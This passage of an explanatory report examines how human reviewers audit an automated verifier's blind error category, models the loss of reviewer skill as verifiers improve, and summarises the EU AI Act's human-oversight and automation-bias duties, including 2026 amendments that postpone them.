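| 100% | 1,480 | 1,380 |
| 80% | 1,850 | 1,720 |
| 50% | 2,970 | 2,750 |

At a minute per item, auditors who recognise 80% of B errors would need about 29 hours for the batch. It is worth spending that time to discover that a blind category exists, but a sample of this size gives a poor estimate of how many errors the category contains. If perfect auditors found three B errors in 1,380 items, their best estimate for the batch would be about 22, but the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 60. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the batch contained fewer than 20, but not that it contained none.

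As in the moderation example, auditors cannot reduce the sample size by choosing items with high verifier scores, though user reports may point them to better places to look. The auditors' form also needs space to record errors that the verifier does not check for.

### Keeping the skill to search unaided

All of these measures assume that reviewers can still recognise an error without help. Gan and Gan model how an organisation might lose that ability. They measure it with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard index of how well someone distinguishes bad items from good ones, which is zero for a person who guesses. In their model, evidence from independent sources adds up when they express it as the square of d′:

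d′² = baseline evidence + trained human skill + evidence from the verifier

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 is the value for a false alarm rate of 5%. In one of their examples, the baseline is 0.25, skill is 2.46 and the verifier adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99 and the organisation detects 91% of errors. If the verifier stops working, the total falls to 2.71 and detection to 50%.

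A good verifier makes extra skill less valuable from day to day. By this formula, one more unit of skill would raise detection by 11 percentage points without the verifier but by only 2 points with it. With the best verifier in the paper, which adds 16, the gain would be about a tenth of a point. An organisation that minimises the combined cost of training and errors will therefore keep less skill as its verifier improves. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations, each of which suffers a breakdown after the verifier has worked for a long time.

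| Verifier | Skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long run of working and broken periods, the organisation with the best verifier still misses the fewest errors, 8.8% against 15.0% for the one with the worst. Its low reserve of skill is a problem only if the errors during a breakdown are unacceptable in themselves. An organisation that has to meet a minimum standard at all times needs enough skill before the breakdown begins, because retraining takes time:

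skill needed at the start = minimum skill ÷ (share of skill kept each period)^(L − 1)

If 10% of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to take effect (L = 4), the organisation must start with 1.37 times the minimum. It can also accept more false alarms for a while. In the simulation, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the third organisation's detection at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%.

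These percentages come from chosen parameters, not from observed workplaces. Gan and Gan assume that people and the verifier supply independent evidence, that someone recognises the breakdown, and that nobody times errors to exploit it. They also note that better verifiers may not reduce the value of skill when false alarms are strictly limited, and that their model leaves out automation bias and gives no guarantee against unknown kinds of error.

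Even when it is working, the verifier never helps with errors in its blind category (B errors). If finding them takes the same skill as finding the errors it does catch (A errors), a reviewer who loses practice on A errors will miss more B errors every day, with no outage to reveal it. If the skills are separate, the reviewer still gets whatever practice the B errors provide. The model does not show which case is more common.

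There is suggestive evidence that people lose skill in this way. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall. Other industries already require a minimum amount of practice. For example, a licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status.

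Reviewers could get similar practice if the organisation hid the verifier's output on a random share of items until the reviewers had recorded a judgement. These items would also show how well people work unaided. Gan and Gan suggest comparing three scores: people alone, the verifier alone, and both together. In the example above, people score 2.71 and the verifier 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. A lower score would mean that the two sources overlap or that people are not using the verifier's evidence well, for example because they defer to it. If the verifier gives only a flag or pass, some of the shortfall would also come from the lost detail.

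### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would fall into this class. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

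When a system cannot detect certain kinds of error, the duty concerning limitations is the more useful one, because reviewers can act on a statement of what those kinds are.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act places the duty on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect over-reliance, but the deployer's obligations in Article 26 do not mention automation bias. The paper argues that courts could read Article 26 together with the provider's duty and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control. It also warns that providers may treat their duty as a simple requirement to notify users.

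The duty is also hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer deferred to the machine, since people also make mistakes without it. Proof usually requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time a reviewer spent on each case.

In some cases people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. A reviewer applying EU discrimination law might still find the result lawful, so a court could not simply treat the reviewer's approval as evidence of over-reliance.

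The duty does not apply to a system on the list of high-risk uses if the provider itself decides that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such systems.

Experiments so far give little reason to think that knowing a verifier can fail is enough to keep reviewers checking. The students in the flight-monitoring experiment knew that their aid could fail but still relied on it too much, and warnings did not measurably help people find unmarked cancers. Parasuraman and Manzey's review was no more encouraging about training and instructions. Most of this evidence concerns in-scope misses, so telling people exactly what a verifier leaves out may work better.

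Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers and deployers should have to take further measures if awareness proves insufficient. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would let the requirements change as evidence accumulates. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in EU institutions, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safe and stresses that overseers need the means and authority to intervene.

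The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It gives providers and deployers more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.
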